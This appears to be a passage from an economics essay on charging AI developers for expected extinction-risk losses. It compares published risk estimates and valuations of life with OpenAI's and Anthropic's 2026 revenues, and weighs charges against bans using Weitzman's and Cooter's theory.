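Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh, discusses whether this is a loss, using a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, what matters is the total amount of wellbeing, so the absence of a happy life is a loss. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not harmed. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value at all.

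On a person-affecting view, future people add nothing to the $82 quadrillion. On the total view, they can add almost any amount, depending on how a government discounts the future. About 130 million people are born each year. If births continued at this rate for ever and each life counted for $10 million, every year without births would add $1.3 quadrillion to the loss. At a discount rate of r, the sum over all future years is

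$1.3 quadrillion ÷ r

The value of future births comes to $26 quadrillion at a 5 per cent discount rate and $130 quadrillion at 1 per cent. Without discounting, a million years of births would be worth about 16,000 times as much as everyone now alive.

Governments discount future money partly because they could invest it in the meantime, but it is unclear why this reason should apply to lives. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives in 500 years. Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, use a rate of zero in their main calculation because they value all generations equally. The $10 million figure comes from people's choices about risk, and people who do not exist make no choices, so applying it to them is an assumption whatever the discount rate.

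Shulman and Thornley would leave future people out of the government's calculation. Many voters do not think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that treated it as one would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democracy could sustain such a policy, and that present lives alone justify large spending.

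Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that the measures lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over that decade. With a world population of up to 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US transport department's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is still more than the cost. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. Leigh reports that the economist Charles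 Jones also found a case for heavy spending on AI risk without counting future generations.

The result depends heavily on the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley call a low bar but support only with their own judgement. If the measures reduced the risk by half as much, the cautious calculation would value them at $323 billion and the measures would fail the test. The argument also concerns spending to reduce the risk, which would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years. A charge on all the remaining risk could deprive Americans of an entire technology. Shulman and Thornley count the loss of useful technologies among the burdens that would turn voters against a policy justified by concern for future people. Voters might object to a charge for the same reason, even if it counted only people alive today.

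### A catastrophe that kills a million people

If an AI system helps someone release a virus that kills a million people, the deaths cost $10 trillion at $10 million a life, or about 9 per cent of a year's world output. The coronavirus pandemic suggests that the full cost would be higher. The $16 trillion estimate of the pandemic's cost to the United States dates from October 2020 and, according to Shulman and Thornley, assumed 625,000 deaths. At $10 million each, those deaths account for $6.25 trillion, which leaves almost $10 trillion for all other losses. In a talk reported by Reason, Posner made a smaller allowance for losses beyond the deaths themselves. He put the cost of an attack that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million a life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering, which comes to $10 million a death.

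A million deaths are much easier to price than extinction, because almost everyone would survive and the world economy could absorb the cost. A virus that killed a million people would cause a loss of $10 trillion, compared with $82 quadrillion for extinction, so it would have to be 8,200 times as likely to add as much to the charge. If the annual risk of extinction is one in 20,000, the superforecasters' estimate, the virus would need a probability of 41 per cent a year.

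## The calculated charge compared with developers' revenues

On most published estimates of the risk, a charge equal to the expected loss would exceed the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, now about $108 billion a year. If the loss from extinction is $82 quadrillion, the charge reaches that amount at an annual extinction risk of 1 in 760,000, and the tournament superforecasters' estimate of the risk is about 38 times as high. If the loss is only $2 quadrillion, their estimate implies a charge of about $100 billion a year, close to the two companies' revenue.

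### Three published calculations

One calculation appears in a reader's comment under a post on the forum LessWrong. Nate Soares, who writes there as So8res (2023), in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, argued on 28 November 2023 that AI laboratories should have to buy insurance against the apocalypse, at premiums that depend on how recklessly they behave. The commenter worked out what the premium might be, starting from the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent probability of extinction by 2100. The comment values the world at 20 times its annual output and has AI companies pay in 77 equal yearly instalments. With world output at $100 trillion, the steps are:

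20 × $100 trillion = $2 quadrillion

0.38% × $2 quadrillion = $7.6 trillion

$7.6 trillion ÷ 77 years = about $100 billion a year

Charging in equal instalments comes to almost the same amount as charging each year for that year's 1 in 20,000 risk. The result is low, as the commenter acknowledges, because it leaves out the value of human life. With a loss of $82 quadrillion, the same method gives about $4 trillion a year. The calculation also assumes that world output stays at its 2023 level until 2100, although economic growth would increase the loss.

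The commenter worried that a regulator could use this method to bankrupt a small start-up with a number that nobody could check. Anyone with more than a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year, because $2 quadrillion divided by 25 million is $80 million, or about $1 million for each of the 77 years. Nobody can distinguish a risk that small from no risk at all. The worry applies less to the $100 billion charge, since 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 260, which is not a negligible probability.

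Extinction Bounties multiplies its loss figure of $82 quadrillion by six probabilities, each ten times the one before, to calculate the expected harm. The expected harm is $82 billion at one in a million, $8.2 trillion at one in 10,000, $820 trillion at one in 100 and $8.2 quadrillion at one in ten. The website gives no period for these probabilities, so the amounts are annual charges only if the probabilities are annual. Its author considers the amounts far too large to impose on people or companies.

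The website adapts a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the fine for an offence equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the authorities detected only one in ten secret training runs, each fine would have to be ten times the expected harm. A developer that operates openly cannot escape the charge, so the government would not need to raise it to account for undetected runs.

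In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil considers a single AI system whose training and deployment create a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. He would set the total punitive damages at a millionth of the loss from extinction, but he does not put a dollar figure on that loss. If it is $82 quadrillion, the damages are $82 billion, and if it is $2 quadrillion, they are $2 billion. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, so the damages for one model would equal either more than a year of its revenue or about eleven days' worth.

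Courts would divide this sum among the people whom the system had injured in smaller accidents. Weil calculates each plaintiff's share, S, as

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, here $82 billion. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is all the compensable harm that the system could be expected to cause. E_P is an elasticity that measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected with the risk of extinction. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of extinction, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. E_A is the average elasticity for all the injuries.

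A plaintiff who accounts for 1 per cent of the compensable harm would receive $820 million if their injury has the average elasticity, and $410 million if it has half that. If the accidents turn out as expected, the shares add up to N, so the developer's total bill depends only on the probability and the value of the loss. Weil's damages apply per system, not per year, so a developer that released five such systems in a year could owe $410 billion.

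### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which required it to disclose its accounts. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which cites the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

OpenAI is still a private company, and the evidence on its revenue is weaker. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one unnamed person for the $10 billion figure, but *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes documents seen by The Wall Street Journal that support it. The documents show an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, equal to 109 per cent of revenue, which implies revenue of $10 billion.

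Together the two companies had about $27 billion in revenue in the quarter, a run rate of $108 billion a year. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so for companies growing this fast it is much higher than revenue over the past twelve months. Anthropic's filing gives revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee for the year to September and about 5,300 employees, or roughly $35 billion in total. Its run rate is almost twice that. OpenAI told investors that its run rate had reached about $50 billion by the end of September. Using that figure instead of four times its quarterly revenue would raise the combined run rate to $118 billion.

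The total also mixes two ways of counting. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If OpenAI used Anthropic's method, the total would be higher.

A more serious problem is that the hazard estimates cover every developer's AI, while the revenue figure covers only two companies. This makes the charge look less affordable than it would be for the whole industry.

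### Charges for different risks and losses

The table below shows the charge for four annual hazards and three values of the loss. The lowest value is 20 times world output, the middle one adjusts the value of each life to local incomes, and the highest counts $10 million for each person alive. Charges above $108 billion are in bold.

| Annual hazard | Loss of $2 quadrillion | Loss of $13 quadrillion | Loss of $82 quadrillion |
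|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (Weil's example) | $2 billion | $13 billion | $82 billion |
| 1 in 20,000 (superforecasters) | $100 billion | **$650 billion** | **$4.1 trillion** |
| 1 in 1,000 (AI Impacts median over 100 years) | **$2 trillion** | **$13 trillion** | **$82 trillion** |
| 1 in 200 (AI Impacts median over 20 years) | **$10 trillion** | **$65 trillion** | **$410 trillion** |

At a hazard of 1 in 1,000 or more, even the smallest charge is over 18 times the two companies' revenue, so they could not pay it whichever value is used for the loss. The largest charge, $410 trillion, is nearly four times world output. The value of $10 million per life is unreliable when the risk is that high, but even if the loss is instead valued at $2 quadrillion, the charge at the same hazard is more than 90 times their revenue.

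At a hazard of one in a million, all three charges are below revenue, but Weil chose that probability to illustrate his formula, not as a forecast. Freitas-Groff's lowest average, a 0.03 per cent probability of extinction by 2070, is the lowest of the estimates from surveys, forecasts and past events. That is roughly 1 in 160,000 a year, which gives a charge of about $500 billion if the loss is $82 quadrillion and about $80 billion if it is $13 quadrillion.

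The superforecasters' charge of $100 billion is too close to the companies' revenue to say with any confidence whether it exceeds that revenue. World output is now about $110 trillion, and 20 times that is $2.2 quadrillion, which raises the charge to $109 billion. This is just above the revenue of $108 billion but below the $118 billion that OpenAI's September run rate would give.

### The break-even risk

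Dividing revenue by the loss gives the break-even risk, which is the annual hazard at which the charge takes all of the revenue:

break-even risk = revenue ÷ loss

With revenue of $108 billion, the results are:

| Loss | Break-even risk per year |
|---|---|
| $82 quadrillion | 1 in 760,000 |
| $13 quadrillion | 1 in 120,000 |
| $2 quadrillion | 1 in 19,000 |
| $0.5 quadrillion | 1 in 4,600 |

The last row uses the lowest valuation, which counts only the world's existing assets. Its break-even risk is about 0.02 per cent a year, so at any higher risk the charge exceeds revenue whichever valuation a government chooses. The tournament's AI experts gave a probability that works out at 0.04 per cent a year, which is above that threshold, so the dispute over the value of a life doesn't change the result on their estimate. It does on the superforecasters' estimate, which gives a charge of $25 billion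 at the lowest valuation and $4.1 trillion at $82 quadrillion.

OpenAI and Anthropic create only part of the danger, and the break-even risk also shows how large their part must be for the charge to exceed their revenue. They must be responsible for more than 1/38 of the superforecasters' hazard if the loss is $82 quadrillion, or more than 1/6 if it is $13 quadrillion. As two of the leading developers, they could easily account for 1/38. A share of 1/6 is also plausible, but nobody has measured it.

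A developer could lower the charge by making its systems safer. At $82 quadrillion, the two companies would have to eliminate 97 per cent of the superforecasters' hazard to bring the charge down to their revenue, and 99.7 per cent to bring it down to a tenth of their revenue, which would leave a hazard of about 1 in 7.6 million. They would also have to convince whoever sets the charge that they had done it, and no existing test can show that a risk of extinction is that small.

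### The effect of growing revenue

The $100 billion charge the commenter calculated in 2023 was far more than the industry could pay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's revenue for that year as $41 million, so the charge was about 2,400 times as large. OpenAI earned much more, but still a small fraction of $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025.

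Most of the gap closed within the past year. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times its level a year earlier, and Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times its level in the same period of 2025. These growth rates imply that the two companies together were earning about $20 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. The $100 billion charge was five times their revenue then and is slightly less than their revenue now, although the hazard and the loss in the calculation have not changed.

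The $4.1 trillion charge could in theory become affordable in the same way. Combined revenue grew by 48 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, and at that pace it would reach $4.1 trillion a year in early 2029. Such growth is unlikely to last that long. Anthropic's growth had already slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and the company warned investors that it could slow further.

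This comparison also assumes that the hazard is still what the superforecasters estimated in 2022. Revenue has grown largely because AI systems have become more capable, and more capable systems may also be more dangerous. If the hazard had risen fivefold in the past year along with revenue, the charge would still be about five times the companies' revenue. A government that kept using an old estimate could set a charge that developers can afford only because the estimate is out of date.

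### Profit, cash and market value

At today's prices, a developer could pay only part of its revenue as a charge, because revenue also has to cover chips, electricity and staff. A company with no other source of money would therefore close if the charge exceeded its revenue, and might close at a lower charge. The $82 billion charge in the table's first row would take 76 per cent of the revenue of two companies that already spend more than they earn.

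Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss exceeded its revenue. If only current operating profit counts, neither company can afford any charge. Anthropic does make a profit on its adjusted figures, which leave out some costs. Dina gives its adjusted margin as 15 per cent, which is about $10 billion a year at the current pace. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $82 quadrillion, a charge based on a hazard of 1 in 8 million would take all of that profit.

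Anthropic's net loss is a worse guide than its revenue to what it can pay. The loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, five times revenue, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Most of that charge was on convertible notes, which are debts that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss although it paid nobody. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

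Operating profit could also rise if a charge forced developers to cut costs. They spend heavily on training new models, and they could stop training and keep selling the ones they have. But a charge that led them to stop training would end the development of more powerful systems, even if the companies survived. Anthropic would also struggle to cut its costs quickly. It has committed to $895 billion of purchases and leases, about 13 times its annual revenue at the current pace, and almost all of it is for computing.

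Developers could instead raise their prices. The two companies might pass on to customers a charge of $13 billion, which is about 12 per cent of their revenue. To cover a charge equal to their revenue, they would have to double their prices without losing any customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts, which suggests that customers respond to price. But some of those customers may have switched from a competitor, and switching would not help them avoid a charge on every developer.

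A developer could pay the charge from its savings for a while. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company would receive about $79.4 billion from the public sale of shares, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) also reports a private sale of $26 billion to companies including Google and Nvidia. If Anthropic had spent none of its cash since June, it would have about $237 billion. That would cover a charge of $100 billion a year for a little over two years, or a charge of $4.1 trillion a year for three weeks.

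Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $3 trillion, or 28 times their current annual revenue. Anthropic's IPO price valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its shares closed 17 per cent higher on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of roughly $1.75 trillion. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Investors pay this much because they expect large profits later. A company without profits today could therefore sell shares to pay a charge, but only if investors expected some profit to remain after the charge. If they discount future profits at 5 per cent a year, a company expected to earn $150 billion every year for ever is worth $3 trillion. A permanent charge of $150 billion a year would then make both companies worthless. The charge of $100 billion would take two-thirds of their value, and investors might still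 want to keep them open. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, which may suit such risky companies better, making them worthless would take a permanent charge of $300 billion a year.

Judged by market value, developers can afford more than their revenue suggests, but market value changes too fast to be a reliable measure. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors lowered their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed just above $97. The fall removed about $260 billion from Anthropic's value, more than the two companies together earn in two years.

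| What the developers could use | Amount | Break-even risk, loss of $2 quadrillion | Break-even risk, loss of $82 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's adjusted operating profit | $10 billion a year | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| Combined revenue | $108 billion a year | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 760,000 |
| Expected profits at a 5% discount rate | $150 billion a year | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 550,000 |
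| Anthropic's cash, all spent in one year | $237 billion | 1 in 8,400 | 1 in 350,000 |
| Combined market value, all spent in one year | $3 trillion | 1 in 670 | 1 in 27,000 |

At the superforecasters' hazard of 1 in 20,000, if the loss is $82 quadrillion, a single year's charge would be more than both companies are worth, so the choice of yardstick does not affect the result. If the loss is $2 quadrillion, the charge is ten times Anthropic's adjusted profit and about equal to combined revenue, but less than the profits that investors seem to expect.

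Expected profit is the best of these measures for predicting whether a developer would continue, because a company that can pay the charge may still have no reason to. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, could pay a large charge out of its advertising business for some time, but this would make sense only if it expected AI to bring in more than the charge and the other costs of AI combined.

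## Tax theory: when a correctly set charge stops an activity

A charge equal to the expected loss shuts down a developer if it could not make a profit after paying the charge, however much it spent on safety. The charge then has the same effect as a ban, except that the developer can reopen without a change in the law once its systems are safe enough. Whether a government should prefer the charge or an explicit ban depends mostly on what its officials can measure.

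### The condition for closure

Suppose a developer has yearly revenue R and yearly costs C, counting only the costs it would save by closing. It can also spend an amount s on safety. Call the annual risk of extinction that it creates p(s), because the risk depends on that spending. If extinction would cost L, the charge is p(s) × L, and the developer's yearly profit is

R − C − s − p(s)L

The developer stays open only if this is at least zero for some value of s. The highest annual risk it can afford is therefore

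(R − C − s) ÷ L

Suppose a developer's margin, R − C, is $10 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, and the loss from a catastrophe is $82 quadrillion. If safety cost nothing, the developer could afford the charge on a risk of up to about 1 in 8 million. If it had to spend $5 billion on safety, half the margin would be left for the charge, and the risk could be no more than about 1 in 16 million. If it had to spend $9 billion, the limit would be about 1 in 82 million.

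Safety spending lowers the charge but also uses up the money for paying it, so the outcome depends on how much safety a dollar buys. Nobody has measured this, as the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out. His model counts safety knowledge by how many times it halves the danger, and the same unit is useful here. Suppose the developer starts at the superforecasters' 1 in 20,000, as if it created all of that risk, and each halving costs it a fixed sum h every year. It should keep spending until one more dollar on safety saves exactly one dollar of charge. This happens when

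p(s)L = h ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44h

| Yearly cost of each halving | Best safety spending | Remaining risk | Remaining charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $6.2 billion | 1 in 114 million | $0.7 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $750 million | $8.9 billion | 1 in 76 million | $1.1 billion | About zero |
| $1 billion | $11.5 billion | 1 in 57 million | $1.4 billion | −$2.9 billion, so it closes |

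The developer can stay in business if each halving of the risk costs less than about $750 million a year. If the loss were $2 quadrillion instead, that limit would rise to about $1.4 billion. The limit less than doubles even though the loss is 41 times smaller, because the developer needs only about five fewer halvings. If every halving costs the same, the cost of safety matters more than the long-disputed value of a life. That assumption may be too favorable to developers, since later halvings could cost far more than early ones or be impossible.

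### A ban that can end by itself

A statute that forbids frontier AI stays in force until the legislature repeals it, however safe the technology becomes. A charge falls as the risk falls, so a developer that has closed can reopen once it can afford the lower charge. Because the charge depends on each developer's risk, a careful developer can also stay open when a reckless one has to close.

Weil wants developers to respond to this kind of pressure by waiting. He said on AXRP that if a developer thinks releasing a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, it should hold the system back for perhaps six months, until there are better tools for understanding how models work. If extinction is valued at $82 quadrillion, the charge for that release would be $82 billion. A developer that expected to earn $100 billion from the system could release it immediately and keep $18 billion.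 But if waiting halved the risk, the charge would fall by $41 billion, so the developer should wait unless the delay would cost more than that.

A legislature could also write a ban that allows sufficiently safe systems, for example by forbidding only those with an annual risk above 1 in 8 million. That limit would be the same for everyone, while the limit under a charge rises with profit. A developer with a margin of $100 billion could afford the charge on an annual risk of 1 in 820,000, about ten times as high. In Pigou's theory, the limit should rise with profit because profit is evidence of how much good the activity does, though this evidence is incomplete when developers do not capture all the benefits.

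The two also differ in how a government can enact and run them. Faivre and Cen (2026), who list catastrophic risk among the external harms of AI, note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, while other laws often need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster. They also want a tax on AI to pay for oversight. A charge that closes the industry would raise nothing, so the government would have to find other funding for the inspectors who decide when a developer may reopen.

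The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah (2025) argues in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* that a regulatory tax should ideally raise no revenue, because this shows that it has eliminated the taxed behaviour. But a tax on AI risk would raise nothing whether developers had removed the risk or stopped developing AI, so zero revenue would not show which had happened. Avi-Yonah prefers taxes to bans partly because America's Prohibition failed and a fairly heavy alcohol tax replaced it. A charge of several hundred times a developer's margin is more like Prohibition than like the alcohol tax, which people can pay and go on drinking.

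### No reward for partial progress

A developer far above the threshold gains nothing by becoming somewhat safer. At a risk of 1 in 20,000 and a loss of $82 quadrillion, the charge is $4.1 trillion. If the developer cuts the risk by 90 per cent, the charge falls to $410 billion, which is still 41 times its $10 billion margin, so it stays closed. Reaching the threshold of 1 in 8 million takes almost nine halvings of the risk, and the first eight earn the developer nothing.

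Liability has a similar defect when a developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay all the damages it might owe. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets. It can release a model in a way that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion. If it is liable whether or not it was careless, it has no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

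An advance charge would correct this, because the developer would owe $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other. If it could afford neither, the charge would not reward progress, but the developer would release nothing, whereas under liability it would choose the more dangerous release.

Ramakrishnan proposes a negligence rule, under which a developer owes nothing if it has taken reasonable care. Even a developer that could never pay for the accident then has a reason to take precautions, since they improve its chance of owing nothing. Under a charge on the remaining risk, even a very careful developer still owes $82 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

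Investors might still pay for all nine halvings at once in the hope of profits after reopening. If success would bring $3 billion a year, as in the table's first row, it would be worth $30 billion at a discount rate of 10 per cent. With a one-in-ten chance of success, investors should put up no more than $3 billion, which is less than Anthropic now spends every month. In Gan's scenario, a developer that devotes all its computing power to safety research needs 2.9 months for each halving, so nine would take about two years, during which it could serve no customers. Gan fitted this pace to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and not to measurements. If the pace is even roughly right, a government that closed the industry and wanted the technology back would probably have to fund the research itself.

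### What one developer adds to the danger

The charge should cover the risk that a developer adds, which is the total risk with the developer in business minus the total risk without it. This added risk can be smaller or larger than the developer's share of the total.

Suppose a developer accounts for half of the risk that the superforecasters estimated, or 1 in 40,000 a year. If nobody took over its work, its exit would remove all of that risk, and the correct charge would be about $2 trillion, with the loss from a catastrophe valued at $82 quadrillion. If rivals took over 80 per cent of the work at the same level of danger, its exit would remove a risk of only 1 in 200,000, and the charge would be $410 billion.

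The developer's presence might instead make its rivals hurry. If the rivals would create a risk of 1 in 50,000 without the developer, but create a risk of 1 in 40,000 because they are racing against it, the developer is responsible for that difference as well as for the risk it creates itself. It then adds a total risk of 1 in 33,000 and should pay about $2.5 trillion.

With a catastrophe valued at $82 quadrillion, a developer with a $10 billion margin could afford the charge only if, were it to close, others would take over at least 99.5 per cent of the danger it creates. At $2 quadrillion, 80 per cent would be enough, so the developer could plausibly argue that its exit would reduce the danger too little to justify closing it.

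That argument should count only when the replacements do not pay the charge. If an American rival expands to fill the gap, it pays for the risk it adds, so the first developer needs no discount. Suppose a government gave two equal developers the 80 per cent discount anyway, because each would replace the other. Together they would create a risk of 1 in 20,000 but pay for a risk of only 1 in 100,000. Each could correctly say that its own exit would change little, even though closing both would remove all of the risk.

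The discount is therefore mainly about foreign developers. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's most advanced work halted. Gan separates the hazard of having a dangerous model in use, which builds up every month, from the hazard of advancing to a stronger model, which is the same however slowly developers advance. A year without the stronger model removes a year of the monthly hazard. But if a foreign developer makes the same advance a year later, the hazard of advancing is only postponed, unless someone has used the year to make the advance safer.

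Faivre and Cen warn that companies may also move their computing to countries with lower taxes. Avi-Yonah would tax AI according to where its users are, since users move less easily than servers. This suits the harms he has in mind, such as false statements about people. But the danger of extinction does not depend on where the customers live, so a developer with no American customers would escape an American charge of this kind while endangering Americans as much as before. A ban in one country would also fail to reach developers elsewhere, and Weil expects a worldwide ban to be extraordinarily difficult to enforce. He concedes that part of this criticism applies to liability too, but considers liability much easier to achieve.

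### Fixing the price or fixing the amount

*Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, examines when a regulator should set a price and when it should order a quantity. To control pollution, it can tax emissions and let firms decide how much to clean up, or it can order a certain amount of cleanup. Both methods give the same result if the regulator knows every cost and benefit. But if cleanup is more expensive than the regulator expected, firms under an order still do the full amount and waste money, while firms under a tax clean up less and the public suffers more pollution.

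Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse. For small errors, the advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ 2(C″)²

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit of cleaning. C″ is how quickly that cost rises as firms clean more. B″ is how quickly the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is usually negative because each further unit helps less than the last. A price is better when the cost of an extra unit rises faster than its benefit falls.

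The formula favours a price when it is applied directly to the risk of extinction. The expected loss is probability times L, so each one-in-a-million of risk removed is worth $82 billion, however much has already been removed. B″ is then zero and the result is positive. Uncertainty about the benefits does not appear in the formula because it harms both methods equally, so the disagreement over the value of human life is not in itself a reason to prefer a ban.

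A government cannot measure a developer's risk directly. It would have to control something it can observe, such as computing power, and the danger might jump at some level, for instance when a system first becomes able to escape human control. Weitzman's example of such a jump is the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming. Near that point, a small mistake in the price can do great damage, and he concludes that regulators shouldn't "fool around" with prices. A regulator can also check compliance with some limits without estimating the danger. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that developers devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to customers and 25 per cent to published safety research.

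Weitzman's formula also assumes that costs and benefits vary independently. But the systems that most need safety work may be the hardest to make safe. A price would then lead developers to do less of this work on the systems where it is most valuable. Weitzman shows that this is a reason to set a quantity instead.

The AI Futures Project also proposes a direct limit on danger, giving 1 per cent existential risk per company per month as an example. By Gan's conversion, this is about 11 per cent over a year, roughly 900,000 times the 1 in 8 million that a developer with a $10 billion margin could afford under a full charge. With an existential catastrophe valued at $82 quadrillion, a company at that limit would owe about $9 quadrillion a year, some 80 times world output. The limit is meant for companies that keep operating while a rival is months behind, but a full charge would let them operate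 only at a far lower level of risk.

### Whether a regulator could simply say yes or no

Weil says that regulators who could measure a system's danger before its release could simply decide whether to allow it, but he adds that a tax might still be useful because the benefits are uncertain. Supporters of a charge can build on this by arguing that a regulator that knows the risk still has to compare it with the benefits and with the cost of making the system safer, and that developers know more about both.

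Suppose two developers each want to release a system with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. One expects to earn $100 billion from it and the other $50 billion. With a charge of $82 billion, only the first goes ahead. A regulator that knew only the risk would have to allow both releases or neither, and if it asked about expected earnings, both developers would have reason to exaggerate.

The same is true of safety costs. Under a limit of 1 in 8 million, the developer in the earlier table that pays $1 billion for each halving of risk would spend $8.7 billion to meet the limit and stay open to earn the remaining $1.3 billion, while imposing an expected loss of $10 billion on the world. The developer that pays $500 million would meet the limit but reduce risk no further, although further halvings would be worth far more than they cost. A limit of 1 in 114 million would lead both to the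 right decision, but a regulator would need to know safety costs to choose it, whereas it needs to know only the harm to set a charge.

This advantage may be small for frontier AI. Weitzman finds that prices do best when many producers have unrelated costs, because the price leads high-cost producers to produce less and low-cost producers to produce more. Only a few companies develop frontier systems, and they use similar technology. The companies' knowledge of the benefits also matters only if it could change the decision. A developer facing a charge of $4.1 trillion would need benefits about 400 times its $10 billion margin to justify proceeding.

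A charge and a limit on acceptable risk both depend on an estimate of the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which recommends that companies experiment with such limits, warns that the risk is extremely hard to estimate and that limits may encourage artificially low estimates. Both problems also apply to a charge.

A ban can sometimes rely on a cruder test than a charge can. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines, where officials can hardly measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but can easily check whether a mine has installed the required equipment. An AI regulator could check whether a developer has taken specified precautions, even if it could not tell a risk of 1 in 8 million from one of 1 in 80 million. It could not calculate a charge from that check, because the charge for the higher risk would be ten times larger.

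Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), summarised in *The Carrot and the Stick* (*Regulation* magazine, 1985), offers a rule for choosing between prices and sanctions. A price is money that people pay for doing something the law permits, and a sanction is a penalty for something it forbids. A price varies with the harm, while a sanction jumps as soon as someone exceeds the legal limit. Most people therefore stay well within the limit, and moderate changes in the penalty hardly affect them. The charge on AI is a price by this definition, but a developer that owes 400 times its margin would respond to it as to a sanction, and halving or doubling the charge would not change its behaviour.

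Cooter also thinks some wrongs should not be for sale at any price. Someone who regards endangering everyone without their consent as such a wrong would want a ban even if a developer could afford the charge.

For other cases, Cooter recommends a price when officials can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is right, and a sanction when they know the right amount but cannot measure the harm in each case. Officials cannot measure the danger of a particular AI system, which points towards a sanction, but they would also need to know the right amount of the activity. If the loss is $82 quadrillion, a developer with a $10 billion margin that created all of the risk the superforecasters estimated should not continue as it is, even if they had overestimated the danger 400-fold. If the loss is $2 quadrillion, an overestimate of just over tenfold would reverse that conclusion.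 Officials would then know neither the right amount nor the harm, and could not use Cooter's rule to choose between a price and a sanction.

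## Economic models: when stopping is the right result

Charging developers for the whole expected loss can shut down an activity that does more good than harm, because they earn only part of the benefit. Several economists have therefore weighed the risk against what AI could do for everyone. Depending on their assumptions, the highest chance of extinction a society should accept ranges from 1 in 100,000 to more than one in three. The economists disagree mainly about how much people's lives would improve with more wealth, and whether AI would also help people live longer.

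### Benefits that developers do not earn

Firms rarely keep much of the value of what they invent. Competitors copy the invention, prices fall, and most of the gain goes to customers. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated that American innovators keep about 2 per cent of the gains as profit. His *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) extended the analysis to major industries and also found that firms keep only a tiny fraction.

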